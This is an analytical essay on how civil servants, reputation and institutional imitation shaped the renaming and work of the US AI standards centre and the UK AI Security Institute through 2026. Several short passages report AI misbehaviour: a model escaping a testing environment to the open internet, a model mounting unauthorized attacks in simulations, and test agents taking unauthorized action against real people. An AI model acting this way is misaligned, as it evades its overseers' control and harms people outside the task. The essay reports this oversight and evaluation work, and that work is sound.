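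Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan looked for resistance during Trump's first term. Their 2023 article draws on 127 interviews with mid- and high-level civil servants, according to a summary by Hamilton College (2024), where Kucinskas teaches. Most were unhappy with the administration but tried to comply. In a podcast with Grossmann, *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, Kucinskas said the sample included 77 people, some of whom she interviewed more than once between 2017 and 2020. Few reported working slowly on purpose, because it went against their professional culture. Some replaced the words "climate change" in project descriptions, though others said they changed their wording for every new administration. Only about five people resisted openly. One of them, a lawyer, told appointees that a plan was illegal while a more senior Republican appointee was protecting her.

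None of the 77 was a Republican, and Kucinskas had first looked for volunteers at protest marches, so her sample should have had a higher share of resisters than the civil service as a whole. But only seven of the 391 people who filled in her team's questionnaires at two marches were civil servants who gave an interview, and people who had sabotaged a policy would have had good reason not to tell a sociologist.

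Trump's appointees remember more resistance. *Tales From the Swamp*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's policies, accepts that most career employees follow orders but says that a "significant minority" do not. In one example, Education Department staff assigned to politically sensitive regulations produced drafts that would not have survived in court, so appointees wrote most of the text themselves. That may have been sabotage, but incompetence or a different view of the law could also explain the drafts.

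How officials respond may also depend on whether they see the government as legitimate. Meyer-Sahling (2021) used a survey of 1,700 Brazilian public servants under President Temer, whose government many people considered illegitimate. He argues that the officials most committed to public service were more likely to speak out and to sabotage policies they saw as harmful. The same commitment led many of the officials Golden studied to cooperate, because they accepted that Reagan had a mandate.

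### The case for staying and adapting

Officials who stay and adapt may see doing so as their democratic duty. Golden quotes one who said, "there's been an election and nobody elected me". An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told her that staff have a responsibility to help carry out a new policy if it is lawful and moral. Kucinskas told Grossmann that James Sherk, who advised Trump in his first term, went further and used the constitutional case for presidential control to argue that employees who don't serve the president should be easier to dismiss.

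*Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025) replies that civil servants owe loyalty to the Constitution, the law, their profession and the public as well as to the president, and that these loyalties can conflict. On this view, adapting to an elected president's priorities is often right, but not always. Democratic duty could justify a tester at the US center keeping a result internal when told to, but could hardly justify changing it.

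Golden defends arguing with leaders as part of an official's duty, because leaders who hear no objections make worse decisions. She also distinguishes loyalty from neglect, which helps separate two kinds of staff who look equally cooperative from outside. Those who object and then carry out the decision are doing what the defenders of adaptation want, while those who say nothing because colleagues have lost their jobs deprive the minister of advice.

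### Who leaves after an election

Most American civil servants stay when the president changes. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016), Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis followed 3.5 million federal employees outside the military departments from 1988 to 2011. About 7.7 percent of career members of the Senior Executive Service left in a normal year, compared with 9.3 percent in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people out of 7,000. Employees just below that level were slightly less likely than usual to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because departures above them had created chances for promotion.

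Senior career executives were more likely to leave when the president disagreed with their agency's outlook. An agency would normally lose 19.8 percent of them over three years. A change of president added 1.4 percentage points, ideological disagreement with the president added 2.8, and being a low priority for the president added 1.9. An agency facing all three would lose 25.9 percent, nearly a third more than normal, though about three quarters of its executives would stay.

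Bolton and colleagues explain these decisions with a model in which officials care about pay, about policy and about their own influence over it. Suppose an official's preferred policy is D points away from what the leaders would choose alone, and v is her influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Policy then ends up (1 − v)D points from what she wants. Leaving aside how she weighs policy against pay, her dissatisfaction is

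(1 − v)²D²

The model assumes that she has no influence once she leaves. With an invented D of 4, the results are:

| | Half influence (v = 0.5) | No influence (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 4 | 16 |
| She leaves and still cares about the policy | 16 | 16 |
| She leaves and stops caring | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement drives an official out if she would stop caring once she had left. If she would still care, she has a reason to stay while she has influence, and that reason gets stronger as the disagreement, D, increases. Taking away her influence adds 12 points to the case for leaving in both situations. As in Gailmard and Patty's model, leaders who exclude experts from decisions may therefore lose more of them than leaders who only announce a policy the experts dislike.

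### Working less hard

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. It found that the share of Democrats in civil service jobs stayed nearly constant whichever party held the White House. This fits the turnover study, since a hundred or so extra departures among senior executives would barely change the makeup of the whole federal workforce. Staff who stay may still put less into the job.

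Spenkuch and colleagues then studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under presidents of the other party. Under a president of the other party, cost overruns rose by about 1 percent of the contract's initial value, or $100,000 on a $10 million contract. This increase is about 6 percent of the average overrun. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late when the president was from the other party.

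Low morale explains this pattern better than sabotage does. The increase was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort makes the most difference. In surveys, federal employees also reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. Managers showed no sign of giving politically mismatched officers harder contracts.

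AI testing has no agreed price to measure such a loss of effort against, so a discouraged tester who intends no sabotage could still miss flaws without anyone noticing.

### What the theory predicts for AI specialists

Many of Golden's officials stayed partly because they had nowhere else to go, whereas AI specialists usually have other options. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, cites Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer, who complained that much higher wages draw experts to private laboratories. The Biden administration had planned to make up for the shortage by hiring more than 500 AI and technology experts in a year. Frazier warned that the cuts planned at NIST in February 2025 would also discourage people from applying.

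Hirschman's theory therefore predicts more exit and less voice among AI specialists than among the officials Golden interviewed. Someone on a fixed term can let the appointment run out instead of resigning in protest. Sabotage should be rare, because leaving is easier for a specialist who strongly objects, and faking or spoiling a test would risk her professional reputation. But Golden also found that officials new to an agency, who had not yet absorbed its norms, were more likely to resist, and in 2025 nearly everyone at the US center was new.

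When staff can easily leave, an agency's mission can also change without anyone changing their mind. On the 0-to-10 scale of strictness, a team of six testers who prefer 8 and four who prefer 5 would average 6.8. If three of the stricter testers left and the director replaced them with people who prefer 4, the average would fall to 5.6, and half of the six people most likely to object would be gone. In a small team, a single departure can have a more immediate effect. If only one person knows how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, those tests stop when that person leaves.

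Evidence for this kind of selection in the wider civil service is weak, because Spenkuch and colleagues found almost no change in its political makeup after elections. Such selection is more plausible in a small office whose staff can easily find better-paid work.

Frazier considers whether such a change, by removing more cautious staff, would help a president who wants faster AI progress. He answers that NIST carries out technical work and does not set national priorities. That is mostly right, but its technical staff still choose test methods and decide which surprising results to pursue.

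### Staff at the two bodies

The government's dismissals in March 2025 included none of NIST's technical staff, so any later losses among the testers would have to come mainly from other causes. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the US center had "experienced departures". The report included no names or numbers, and no information on where people went or who replaced them, so it is impossible to tell whether they resigned in protest, moved to better-paid jobs or reached the end of their appointments.

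Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, was still there in July 2026, although he could presumably have returned to private research. This is some evidence against the idea that people committed to AI safety left quickly. His staying is consistent with the model if testing continued and he kept some influence over it. The model also predicts more departures after June 2026, when the pause on reports reduced what the staff could achieve. The Associated Press report gives no dates for the departures, so it cannot confirm this prediction.

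The lack of a permanent director is less likely to make staff leave than it may seem. Amanda Rutherford, whom Grossmann interviewed in the same podcast, found in a study with Taha Hameduddin that senior officials were more satisfied, and less likely to want to leave, when political posts above them were vacant.

There are also signs that staff are objecting. The two former officials who described the center's new reporting arrangement to the Associated Press knew about ongoing conversations, so somebody in government was probably still talking to them. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. People who have left can therefore speak for colleagues who feel unable to. But leaks about the center can also come from people other than its testers. A senior Commerce official gave the account of Howard Lutnick's invitation to the White House, and some of Kucinskas's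 interviewees suspected that appointees were behind leaks in Trump's first term.

The theory predicts fewer departures over policy at the UK institute than at the US center, because Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the institute's work would not change. Both compete with AI companies for staff, so the UK departure rate would give a rough idea of how many testers leave for better pay when their instructions stay much the same. A clearly higher rate at the US center would suggest that people were also leaving because of politics, unless American companies were offering more money.

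## Reputation and the renaming of the US center

No statute protects the US center's tasks or its right to publish. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that an agency's reputation can also protect it. If several groups outside an agency believe it does something valuable that nobody else can do, politicians who interfere with it risk angering all of them. A new name might strengthen or weaken that protection, because it may change what people think the agency is for.

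### How a reputation protects an agency

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter asked why some American agencies around 1900 could carry out policies their own officials had designed. The Post Office, for example, had the support of farmers who wanted home mail delivery and moral reformers who wanted obscene material kept out of the mail. No single party represented all these people, so politicians of either party could lose support by opposing the department.

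*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences. The audiences include anyone who watches and judges the agency, such as legislators, companies, scientists and journalists. *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* (Maor, 2016) highlights Carpenter's condition that the agency must offer something no other public body does. If two agencies do the same work equally well, a president can close one and lose very little.

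Carpenter distinguished four dimensions of an agency's reputation: performance (whether it gets results), morality (whether it protects people and treats them decently), procedure (whether it follows fair rules), and technical skill (whether its experts are competent). An agency can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. For example, a testing body with excellent scientists might still look unfair if it warned some companies about a test but not others.

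Carpenter's main example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose history he told in *Reputation and Power* (2010). In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company complained to her superiors. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962, while senators were weakening a drug regulation bill with the Kennedy administration's help. Within weeks President Kennedy had given Kelsey an award and asked for a stronger bill, which Congress passed that October with no opposing votes.

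According to Carpenter, drug companies and politicians were reluctant for years afterwards to fight the FDA in public. A disaster on that scale might have produced a tougher law whatever people thought of the agency, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the FDA's reputation. Still, disasters often discredit the responsible regulator, but this one gave the FDA more power because Americans could see the harm its caution had spared them.

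### Emphasizing what an audience values

As Maor points out, different audiences care about different dimensions of reputation, so the same conduct can help an agency with one audience and hurt it with another. In the 1980s, AIDS activists attacked the FDA for the caution that had made it famous, because their friends were dying while drugs awaited approval. The agency responded by speeding up access to experimental treatments. Madalina Busuioc and Martin Lodge (2016) applied the same idea to accountability, arguing that agencies work hardest to explain themselves where their core reputation is at stake and may do the minimum elsewhere.

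Maor also asks how an agency head's own reputation affects the agency's. The case of Collin Burns, who directed the US center for a few days in April 2026, shows how a head's reputation can cause problems. His work at OpenAI and Anthropic gave him standing with AI researchers, and in an August letter to Howard Lutnick, Khanna called him a "respected AI researcher". But if the reports about his removal are right, he lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic.

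### The wording of 2023 and of 2025

The Commerce Department announced the center in November 2023, and the center published its first strategy in May 2024. Lutnick's June 2025 statement replaced much of the language in that announcement and strategy. The audiences in this table are inferences from the wording.

| Phrase | Source | Likely audience | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| "emerging AI risks" | 2023 announcement | Researchers and people worried about future systems | Technical skill |
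| "authenticating AI-generated content" | 2023 announcement | Members of the public worried about fakes | Morality |
| "AI safety depends on science" | 2024 strategy | Scientists | Technical skill |
| "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" | 2025 statement | Companies and scientists | Performance, technical skill |
| "industry's primary point of contact" | 2025 statement | Companies | Performance |
| "censorship and regulations" | 2025 statement | Trump's supporters | Morality |
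| "demonstrable risks" | 2025 statement | People who thought AI dangers speculative | Technical skill |
| "U.S. dominance" | 2025 statement | Officials and legislators worried about China | Performance |

The U.S. Department of Commerce statement uses the word "safety" only in the center's old name and omits the word "transparent". It no longer includes the task of authenticating AI-generated content, and it replaces "emerging" risks with "demonstrable" ones. According to ABC News, leading AI companies had agreed under Biden to "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models and to share details with the center.

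Science is the main theme that survived the renaming. Lutnick promised to use the department's "vast scientific and industrial expertise", which suited NIST's reputation for measurement. He also complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center had never had the power to impose standards, so the complaint makes more sense as a way to distance it from the Biden administration, for an audience that distrusted anything Biden had founded.

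Reputation theory describes how agencies present themselves, so it fits this episode imperfectly, because the words came from the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the center. Staff may have helped draft the task list, but there is no public evidence that they did. The civil servants Kucinskas interviewed are a clearer case of officials choosing words to protect their work. They replaced "climate change" in their project descriptions during Trump's first term.

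### "Super Intelligence"

The 2026 renaming was also an attempt to manage a reputation, in this case the technology's. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centers. Trump had asked on social media for alternative terms. He issued his September order with leading technology executives beside him, and said the same day that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

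Other government bodies changed their language at the same time. By mid-October NSA (2026) was using the name Super Intelligence Security Center for its own AI security office. NIST also applied the new term to earlier events. The invitation page for a May 2026 workshop described its subject as "AI incident management", but in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) used "SI" instead of "AI" for the same event.

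The center's new name was part of this wider change. "Innovation" now comes before "Standards", most likely to keep the acronym close to the old one. The name could do some harm to the center's technical reputation. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate, which is awkward for a center that has to measure accurately what these systems can do.

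### Protective relabelling or a change of purpose

The 2025 renaming may have protected the center by giving the administration a name it could support while the testers carried on. The statement that MacKenzie relayed, which welcomed the continuation of the "core mission", is close to this view. Or the renaming may have marked a real change of purpose. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece written a month after the announcement, called it a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

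| Evidence | Would favor relabelling | Would favor real change | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers studied | The same ones, in new words | Only those useful against competitors | Work on weapons risks and incidents continues |
| American models | Staff test them as hard as before | Staff test them rarely or gently | Tests continue, but few results are public |
| Staff time | Little goes to trade and competition | A lot goes to them | Almost nothing |
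| Unwelcome findings | Staff record them | Staff leave them out | Several published reports include some |
| Threat to the work | It eases once the name changes | The name makes no difference | The largest cuts had passed before the renaming |

The center's published work suggests that it was relabelled rather than given a new mission. NIST lists the old institute's guidelines on misuse and its joint tests with the UK institute alongside the renamed center's work on AI agents. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better a person can do something, such as make a weapon, with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Safety institutes have studied uplift since they began.

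The word "demonstrable" has also proved less restrictive than it looked in 2025. When Lutnick wrote his statement, a model that acts against its developer's wishes was mostly a prediction. By August 2026, according to Khanna's letter, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, so staff could study the problem and still follow their instructions. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. In its November bulletin, NIST counted malfunctions and unintended actions as incidents, along with misuse.

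Some newer projects are more consistent with a change of purpose. NIST describes a consortium that will focus on "AI innovation and adoption", and an agreement under which the center supports the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies might buy. But the methods are familiar, since all six of the consortium's task groups deal with measurement and evaluation. A safety institute could have done the same work, though it would probably have described it differently.

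The evidence so far suggests that the center's testing changed much less than its language. Carvao's point about long-term risk is hard to judge without knowing how staff spend their time. His point about public accountability seems stronger now than it did in 2025, but the center kept publishing reports for a year under its new name. Reports became scarce only after officials told the center to pause them in June 2026, a decision separate from the renaming.

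It is harder to show that the new name saved the center's work. NIST had spared its technical staff when it dismissed employees three months before Lutnick renamed the center, so the testers might have kept their jobs under the old name too. Even if the new name helped them stay, it did not protect their right to publish.

### Why a technical reputation needs published work

Kolltveit, Karlsen and Askim, in *Understanding reputational concerns within government agencies*, describe a strong reputation as a source of both public support and freedom from political interference. Audiences can provide that protection only if they notice the interference and care about what they would lose. As a simple model, suppose a president gains B from interfering with an agency. Each audience i would impose a political cost cᵢ if it noticed, and it notices with probability pᵢ. The president holds back if

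p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ > B

With invented numbers, publication makes this difference:

| Audience | Cost if it notices | Chance of noticing, with published reports | Chance without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Legislators | 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Companies under test | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Expected cost to the president** | | **7.3** | **3.5** |

A president who would gain 5 from interfering would do so in the second case but not in the first. Stopping publication therefore means that a president loses less by interfering later. The companies would still notice the interference, but they have little reason to complain about easier tests.

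Publication also affects what audiences think the agency is good at. *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies* found that stakeholders need direct contact with an agency before they can judge each dimension of its reputation separately. AI developers have that contact with the US center, but most researchers and legislators know it only through its reports. Without reports, these researchers and legislators may judge its technical skill by what they think of the president.

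A testing body's successes are also harder to see than the FDA's success with thalidomide, which Americans could recognize by comparing their country with those that had sold the drug. If the center finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model and the developer fixes it, outsiders learn of the success only if somebody tells them.

The center can still publish methods, and outside experts can judge them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded to an earlier draft by offering the center research on the reliability of AI agents. Some of the center's work reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale released in October. But universities and companies can write methods and benchmarks too. Very few bodies can test American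 models before their release, so the results of those tests are the center's best claim to unique work. They are also the part of its work that the public has seen least of since June 2026. Executive Order 14409 gave classified tests to other agencies, which weakens the claim further because a president may come to think that the center duplicates them.

An agency that works mostly in secret can still have a strong reputation. Senator Ted Budd praised the National Security Agency's "world-class" expertise in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), although most of that agency's work is secret. But the NSA has had more than seventy years to prove itself to presidents, generals and congressional committees with access to classified material. The center could try to win over a similar closed audience of officials and developers,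 and Budd thought it was already a "trusted resource" for AI companies. But that audience would protect the center much less than a public one, because it would include the White House officials who paused the reports and the companies whose models the center tests.

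## Imitation among institutions and the renaming of the UK institute

Peter Kyle, the British Technology Secretary, took the word "safety" out of the name of the UK's AI institute nearly sixteen weeks before Howard Lutnick did the same to the American one. The international network of these institutes also dropped the word from its name in December 2025. When several public bodies make the same change within a year, they may be copying each other. Sociologists have a theory of why organizations become alike, and a related one about how that affects their daily work.

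### Three pressures toward similarity

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field, such as hospitals or universities, end up so similar. *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of their article, attributes the similarity to the state and the professions, rather than to the usual explanation that competition weeds out inefficient forms. It calls the tendency isomorphism and describes three processes that produce it.

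Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organization depends on for things like money, legal permission or access, and it can be as mild as a hint. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what will work tend to copy somebody who seems to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in the same places, move between employers and take their standards with them.

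The founding of the AI safety institutes looks like a good example of mimetic pressure. Nobody knew how a government should oversee advanced AI, and Britain and the United States chose the same kind of body in the same month. Canada founded its own a year later. Normative pressure probably made the institutes' methods similar too. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and exchange experts, and people who work together that closely are likely to choose similar tests even if ministers rename the institutes.

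Similarity alone doesn't prove that one institute copied another, since both could have dropped the word "Safety" in reaction to the same event. Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that many researchers reversed the original argument by treating isomorphism, or similarity among organizations, as the cause of an idea's spread, when it is a possible result. According to Beckert (2010) in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell also didn't mean to claim that convergence matters more than divergence. The renamings involved both, since Kyle and Lutnick each removed "Safety", but Kyle replaced it with "Security" and Lutnick with "Standards and Innovation".

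### How a name and the work come apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure (its offices, programs and stated goals) from the work its people do each day. They argued that much of the formal structure exists because society expects it. For instance, once psychologists had established personnel selection as a specialty, all sorts of organizations acquired personnel departments. They called such expectations "myths" because organizations follow them whether or not doing so improves the work. An organization that conforms gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive.

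But conforming can interfere with the work. Organizations deal with this by decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan describe as building "gaps between their formal structures and actual work activities". A factory might appoint a sustainability director to satisfy its customers and keep running its machines as before. Decoupling is easier if nobody checks closely, so Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organizations to avoid inspection and rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith".

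The theory of decoupling predicts that a renamed agency's new name will match what outsiders want to hear, that its staff will carry on as before, and that its leaders will not encourage anyone to compare the name with the work.

### From London in 2023 to Munich in 2025

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. The science department's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper also ruled out certifying any system as safe.

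Labour won the general election of July 2024 and inherited the institute from the previous government. Kyle renamed it on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The change of party could explain why the ministers of 2025 wanted something different from the founders, but it cannot explain the date, because Kyle needed no legislation and could have acted in the summer of 2024.

Along with the new name, Kyle announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess how advanced models could contribute to weapons. In its press release, the UK government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

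Ten days later, Kyle explained in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that other programs in his department dealt with bias. He also said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The founding paper shows that this was not true of the institute's original remit.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
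| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | A separate team, which also covers fraud and child sexual abuse |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Included |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other programs in the department |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Ruled out |

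The press release does not mention loss of control, so people who read only the release could easily have thought the change was bigger than it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported a "significant shift" in mission and an institute now dedicated to countering cyber threats. But Kyle said in the speech itself, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He repeated the warning about risks from the models themselves in his letter (2025) to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

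Some critics worried more about the new partners than about the missing topics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, welcomed the possibility that someone would examine the risks of military AI. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready.

### Four explanations for the renaming

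| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the US institute | The American renaming comes first |
| Anticipation of American wishes | The change follows Trump's return and drops what his administration dislikes |
| Labour's growth agenda | The change follows the government's economic plans, and ministers justify it by growth |
| A more accurate label | The work already fits the new name and stays the same |

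Kyle renamed the UK institute before Lutnick renamed the American one, so Kyle could not have been imitating the American name. Lutnick could have copied Kyle in dropping "safety", but there is no evidence that he did, and he did not adopt the word "Security".

France is a more plausible model for Kyle. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the French government created a national institute for AI evaluation and "sécurité" on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the Munich speech. But "sécurité" can mean either safety or security, so the name may not have signaled the choice Kyle made.

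The dates fit much better with the explanation that Britain was anticipating American wishes. At the time of the speech, Trump had been back in office for less than four weeks. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which 60 countries endorsed. The British government cited concerns about national security and global governance.

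The wording also fits this explanation. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and assured his audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The founders had never asked the institute to study freedom of speech, so there was little reason to rule it out unless somebody suspected the institute of censorship. Trump's administration did, as Lutnick's complaint about censorship in June showed. But some British voters may have suspected it too, and Kyle told the committee chair that the change matched "public expectations".

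In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this would be mild coercive pressure. The founding paper acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to advanced models, most of which American companies made. There is no record of an American request. If the British acted on a guess about what Washington wanted, the evidence would be in private conversations and draft speeches.

The growth explanation has the most support in the government's own statements. Ministers had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their program for economic growth through AI, a few weeks before the renaming. Kyle argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, and in the same announcement he presented an agreement with the AI company Anthropic. But the Conservative founders had also argued that safer AI would lead to wider adoption, so this reasoning was not new in 2025. Growth also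 does not explain the word "Security" very well, since a minister thinking mainly of growth might have preferred "Innovation".

The last explanation, that the new name was more accurate, is partly right. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming. None of their titles or summaries mentions bias, though posts on general methods may have touched on it. In May 2024 the institute reported testing models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and testing how well their safeguards worked. "Security" describes most of that work if it means national security. But in the founding paper, the science department had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, which would cover very little of it. Accuracy also doesn't explain why the renaming happened in February 2025 rather than six months earlier.

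The evidence suggests that the institute's existing work made the new name easy to adopt, while the growth plan and Trump's return gave Kyle reasons to adopt it then. The growth plan and Trump's inauguration fell in the same month, so the dates alone cannot show which influenced the decision more. The reference to free speech is the best reason to think that Trump's return had any influence.

### What the institute did next

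The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team was to study whether models can evade control and whether they are inclined to try. It had built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

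The institute's list of posts roughly shows what happened to this work. A post counts here as being about loss of control if its title or summary concerns models that evade oversight, resist control or act against instructions.

| | Before the renaming (from February 2024) | After the renaming (to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 25 | 72 |
| Posts per month | About 2 | About 3.5 |
| Posts on loss of control | 1 | 17 |
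| Share on loss of control | 4% | 24% |

A post can describe either a year's research or a small software release. Somebody else might also sort a few of these posts differently, but the increase is too large to depend on a few doubtful cases. Models also became more capable over the period, so there was more misbehavior to study. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project had raised £27 million from the institute and its partners.

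Through its criminal misuse team, the institute also published its approach to AI-generated child abuse images in December 2025 and, later, a method for measuring how much AI models help with fraud and cybercrime. It also continued to research persuasion, which few people would guess from the word "Security" in its name. This research included an experiment, published in *Science*, on how chatbots change people's minds.

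The institute continued to publish unwelcome results about American models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It also disclosed an embarrassing incident in which AI agents it was testing took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Some work remains secret. The institute left its research on dual-use science out of the agenda, and Kyle had promised in Munich to share certain test results only with allies.

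In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* of April 2026, ministers relied on the institute's published finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had tested before.

The institute's funding probably grew. Its founders had promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026. The size of the annual increase depends on how many years this money covers. Staff numbers are harder to trace. The institute reported more than 30 researchers in May 2024, and by July 2026 it had over three times as many staff as the US center.

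### New leaders in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, giving the institute its second new principal in two years. Labour stayed in power this time, and Kanishka Narayan, AI minister since at least December 2025, kept his job. In September Jade Leung left her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

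Burnham kept the name and made the institute more prominent. In November, its directors warned him in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they called this highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Burnham quoting the letter to a parliamentary committee.

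Burnham had also asked the institute to publish the letter. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

The US center's reports, by contrast, became scarce as it came under closer White House control. The UK institute was also close to the head of government, since Leung worked for both the institute and the prime minister, but the prime minister wanted its warnings made public. Central control can therefore increase or reduce publication, depending on what the leader wants people to hear.

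The institute's legal position did not change. When asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark made no commitment and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). ControlAI, a campaign group, says ministers had promised in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan to put the institute on a statutory basis. In November 2026 the institute was still a research organization within the science department.

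Companies can therefore refuse it access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The AJ Bell article still calls the institute the "AI Safety Institute", nineteen months after Kyle renamed it.

### How well decoupling fits

Part of the record matches what Meyer and Rowan would expect. Kyle justified the new name by citing public expectations, promised that the work would continue, and largely kept the promise. Research on loss of control then grew, although the new name describes that research less well than the old one did.

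But the crime team did the work Kyle had announced, so the new structure was not just for show. The institute also publishes enough for outsiders to compare its name with its activities, whereas Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to discourage such comparisons.

In 2023 ministers promised evaluations of biased outputs and discrimination, but the institute published little or nothing devoted to them. When Kyle removed bias from the mandate, he brought it closer to the institute's work. However, the renaming opened a new gap between the two, over loss of control. In Wilson's terms, Kyle narrowed the mandate, but there is little sign that the staff's mission narrowed with it.

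### The international network as a further test

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

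Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, presented the network's new name as part of a trend. Imitation is possible here, since the network acted ten months after Kyle renamed the UK institute and six months after Lutnick renamed the US one. But its members didn't adopt "Security" or "Innovation" from the institutes' new names. They chose words for technical work that all of them already did, which looks more like compromise than imitation. A network that wanted to keep the United States as a member had an obvious reason to avoid "safety" after Lutnick had removed it, so coercive pressure may explain the change better than imitation does.

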